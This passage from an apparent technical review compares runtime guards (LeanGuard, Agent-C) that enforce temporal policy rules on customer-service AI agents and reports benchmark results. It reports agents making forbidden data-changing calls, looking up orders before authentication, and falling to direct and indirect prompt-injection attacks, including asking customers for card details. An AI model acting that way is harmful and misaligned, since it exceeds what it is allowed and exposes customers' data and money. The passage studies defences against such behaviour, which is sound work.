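In words, there are no refunds until an authentication, and anything may follow it. The version with a logout is

```
([^ra]|a[^l]*l)*(a[^l]*)?
```

The part in the first brackets covers time spent logged out and complete logged-in periods, and the last part covers a logged-in period that is still open. The trace x, a, r, l, a, r matches, but x, a, r, l, r doesn't, because its second refund comes after the logout with no new login in between.

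Regular expressions can state some rules that LTL can't, with or without past operators. One is "every tenth refund needs a manager's approval", which requires counting in tens throughout the session. But a regular expression has to describe the whole trace, including irrelevant events, while the since formula only has to describe the condition for a refund. Combining two rules is also harder with regular expressions, because the standard ones have no "and".

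For most precondition rules, I would choose a language that has *since*, such as Dogwood or LeanGuard, because later events often cancel earlier ones. Dogwood is easier to adopt for a team already using AWS's gateway, if every witness is a tool call and a 24-hour window is long enough. LeanGuard makes more sense where a wrong decision would have serious consequences and somebody on the team can check Lean definitions. Agent-C is attractive if most conditions concern present data and only a few "before" rules depend on history.

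### LeanGuard on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with 114 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. They used five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest also simulated the customer. Each model attempted each task once without a guard, once with a guard that reported only that it had not executed the call, and once with a guard that also listed the failed rules and gave a hint. Each set-up therefore had 1,390 sessions.

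| Result | No guard | Guard, bare denial | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success, all domains | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Task success, retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Task success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Task success, telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the program that counts forbidden calls also blocks them. They show that no call bypassed the gate, but not that the rules were right. The 33 forbidden changes that agents made without a guard are more informative. They occurred in 28 sessions, or 2% of the total. Seventeen of the 33 calls broke a temporal rule, 14 broke a rule about the present state and three were prohibited outright (one call broke both a temporal and a state rule).

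The true number is probably higher than 33. Sankar and colleagues left out violations of the consent rule because they couldn't check afterwards whether a customer had given valid consent. They also left out calls that only read data, though looking up an order before the customer has authenticated, as the agent did in the Sofia Li case, can disclose personal details. Replaying the unguarded sessions turned up 187 calls that broke temporal rules, of which only the 17 changed any data.

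In the two guarded set-ups, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls and classified 411 of them as temporal violations. Of these, 164 broke only rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, leaving 247. The identity rules, which are closest to "refund only after authentication", account for 161 failures: 77 in airline, 66 in telecom and 18 in retail.

LeanGuard's "temporal" category leaves out some rules about history. It classifies a missing confirmation as an authorization failure, although a confirmation is an earlier event that the agent can use up. Agents made 338 attempts to change data without one, so past operators are relevant to more of the stopped calls than the 411 classified as temporal. The largest other group, 534 calls with no permit, is unrelated to history. Nearly all of these calls came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device.

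The guard's effect on task success is less certain. When the guard denied an action without feedback, success fell by 3.8 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). When it gave feedback, success fell by 1.8 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). The true loss with feedback could still be as large as about 4.5 points, based on a rough calculation from the reported p-value.

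Nearly all the loss was in retail, where success fell by 7.9 points even with feedback. One possible reason is the overly strict rule that allows only one modification per order. Every set-up includes this rule, so its share of the loss is unknown. Sankar and colleagues repeated the test with the four-billion-parameter model, running each of 100 tasks four times. Retail success fell again, from 86.9% to 75.0%, while telecom rose from 90.6% to 93.8%.

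### What agents did after a denial

Feedback helped agents recover from denials more often, but they still rarely did. After denials without feedback, agents met the missing requirement and then completed 34 of 620 denied actions (5.5%). With feedback, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%). The number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated fewer of them.

Part of the reason for the low rates is that many denied calls couldn't have succeeded by waiting for another event:

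| What the denied call needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A different tool | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authentication | 298 |
| Different arguments | 252 |
| Nothing, because the agent had already done the action | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy never allows the action | 153 |

Only the 483 denials for a missing earlier step or approval fit the case where the agent can make the missing event happen and try again. No later event can make the 191 repeated actions permissible.

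For the 252 calls with wrong arguments, Sankar and colleagues tried a search that edits the arguments and proves that the policy allows the edited call. It found a correction for 88 of them, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of the corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The team ran the search on saved sessions, so the agents never received the corrections. The search also can't supply a missing authentication, because that requires a change to the history.

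They also compared LeanGuard with two other guards. ToolSafe uses a trained model to check each call, and Progent applies symbolic limits to individual calls. Forbidden changes occurred in 1.6% of sessions with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, neither of which is statistically significantly different from the 2.0% without a guard. Temporal violations were the largest group that got through, making up 14 of 28 calls with ToolSafe and 23 of 41 with Progent. One would expect this of Progent, since it can't refer to the history. But Sankar and colleagues counted violations of LeanGuard's own rules, so the comparison shows how much of that policy the other guards happen to enforce, not how well each would enforce a policy written for it.

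A separate measure partly avoids this circularity. A language model checked the sessions for calls that broke the benchmark's English policy. It flagged 9.7% of sessions without a guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. The judge was the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was also one of the agents, and it sometimes lacked evidence that the gate had. For example, it flagged 18 roaming activations that were correct because the customer's phone was abroad.

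### Prompt injection with a read-only agent

LeanGuard was tested on DTap, a benchmark in which an attacker tries to make an agent do something harmful. It cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which the malicious instruction comes from the user, from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, in which the instruction is hidden in data that the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. Their policy includes history rules, for example that a sensitive change needs an unused confirmation from the last ten minutes. Nobody could give a confirmation in these sessions, so that rule could never be satisfied. Kekatos and colleagues applied approval rules to recorded AgentDojo sessions, and those rules couldn't be satisfied either because the user couldn't reply.

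The effect on ordinary tasks shows how much of the protection came from this set-up:

| Domain | Ordinary tasks solved, no guard | With guard | Direct attacks successful, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
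| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |

In travel, finance and legal work, the guard stopped every direct attack and every useful task. In the medical domain, it blocked patient registration, which most later steps depended on. The agents stayed useful only in telecom, because ordinary tasks there rarely required changing the data.

Another comparison supports the same point without relying on task success. Sankar and colleagues found that, outside the medical domain, LeanGuard would have stopped at least one call in 72.6% of unguarded attack sessions and 76.2% of unguarded ordinary sessions. The policy as they deployed it prevented changes whether or not the session was an attack. That may be sensible for an agent that only answers questions, but it gives little evidence of how well *once* or *since* would protect an agent that is allowed to make refunds.

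Some attacks don't need a tool call. In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the guard had allowed no call that changed data. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a false diagnosis or a request for the customer's card details.

### Agent-C's results and a different definition of success

Kamath and colleagues evaluated Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with both open-weight and commercial models. They measured how often agents conformed to the policies on tool use:

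| Models and guard | Average conformance |
|---|---|
| Open-weight, no guard | 37.79% |
| Open-weight, DynaGuard | 73.8% |
| Open-weight, AgentSpec | 82.27% |
| Open-weight, Agent-C | 100% |
| Commercial, no guard | 80.56% |
| Commercial, Agent-C | 100% |

As with LeanGuard's zeros, the 100% largely follows from the design, since Agent-C doesn't run a call that its solver finds in violation. The results without a guard are more useful because they show that commercial models released in 2025 still broke the policies often enough to matter, even with the policies in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%.

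These figures can't be compared directly with the 2% of sessions that had forbidden changes in the LeanGuard study, though they look much worse. Agent-C's rules cover lookups such as retrieving an order's details, while the 2% covers only calls that changed data. The two studies also used different models and sets of rules.

The studies also seem to disagree about how enforcement affects task performance. Agent-C raised utility from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, while LeanGuard lowered task success. Different definitions may explain much of this disagreement. Kamath and colleagues count a task toward utility only if the agent completes it *and* complies with the policy, whereas Sankar and colleagues measure completion separately from compliance.

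Suppose an unguarded agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 80. Its task success is 80% and its utility is 60%. If a guard blocks the violations and the agent finds a permitted way to complete five of those 20 tasks, task success falls to 65% and utility rises to 65%. Utility is the better measure for a shop that would have to reverse an unauthorized refund anyway. Task success is more useful when someone suspects that a rule is too strict, because utility counts every violation as a failure, whether or not the rule was reasonable.

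A guard can still lower utility. On retail tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard lowered utility from 25.52% to 9.57%, while AgentSpec raised it to 37.39% and Agent-C to 53.31%. Part of Agent-C's advantage may come from generating another call immediately instead of ending with a refusal, so the difference can't be attributed to its rule language alone.

### Past-time against future-time rules

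None of these experiments compares past-time with future-time rules. Sankar and colleagues changed the guard and the feedback but kept the policy's operators the same. Kamath and colleagues compared whole systems, which differ in their rules, their access to data and how they respond to a violation. Kekatos and colleagues came closest with a test in which DejaVu and MonPoly agreed, but it compared two programs rather than two ways of writing a rule.

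A useful experiment would measure how often people or language models correctly translate the same English policy into past-time and future-time formulas. It could take policies with cancelling events, ask one group for *since* formulas and another for *weak until* formulas, and check both against traces that the policies' owners had already judged. There would be no point in comparing the verdicts of correctly written precondition rules, because equivalent past and future forms reject the same call at the same event. Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can translate English into Agent-C's predicates, and Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their Lean rules before people corrected them, but the writer in each case did not have to produce the same rule in both forms.
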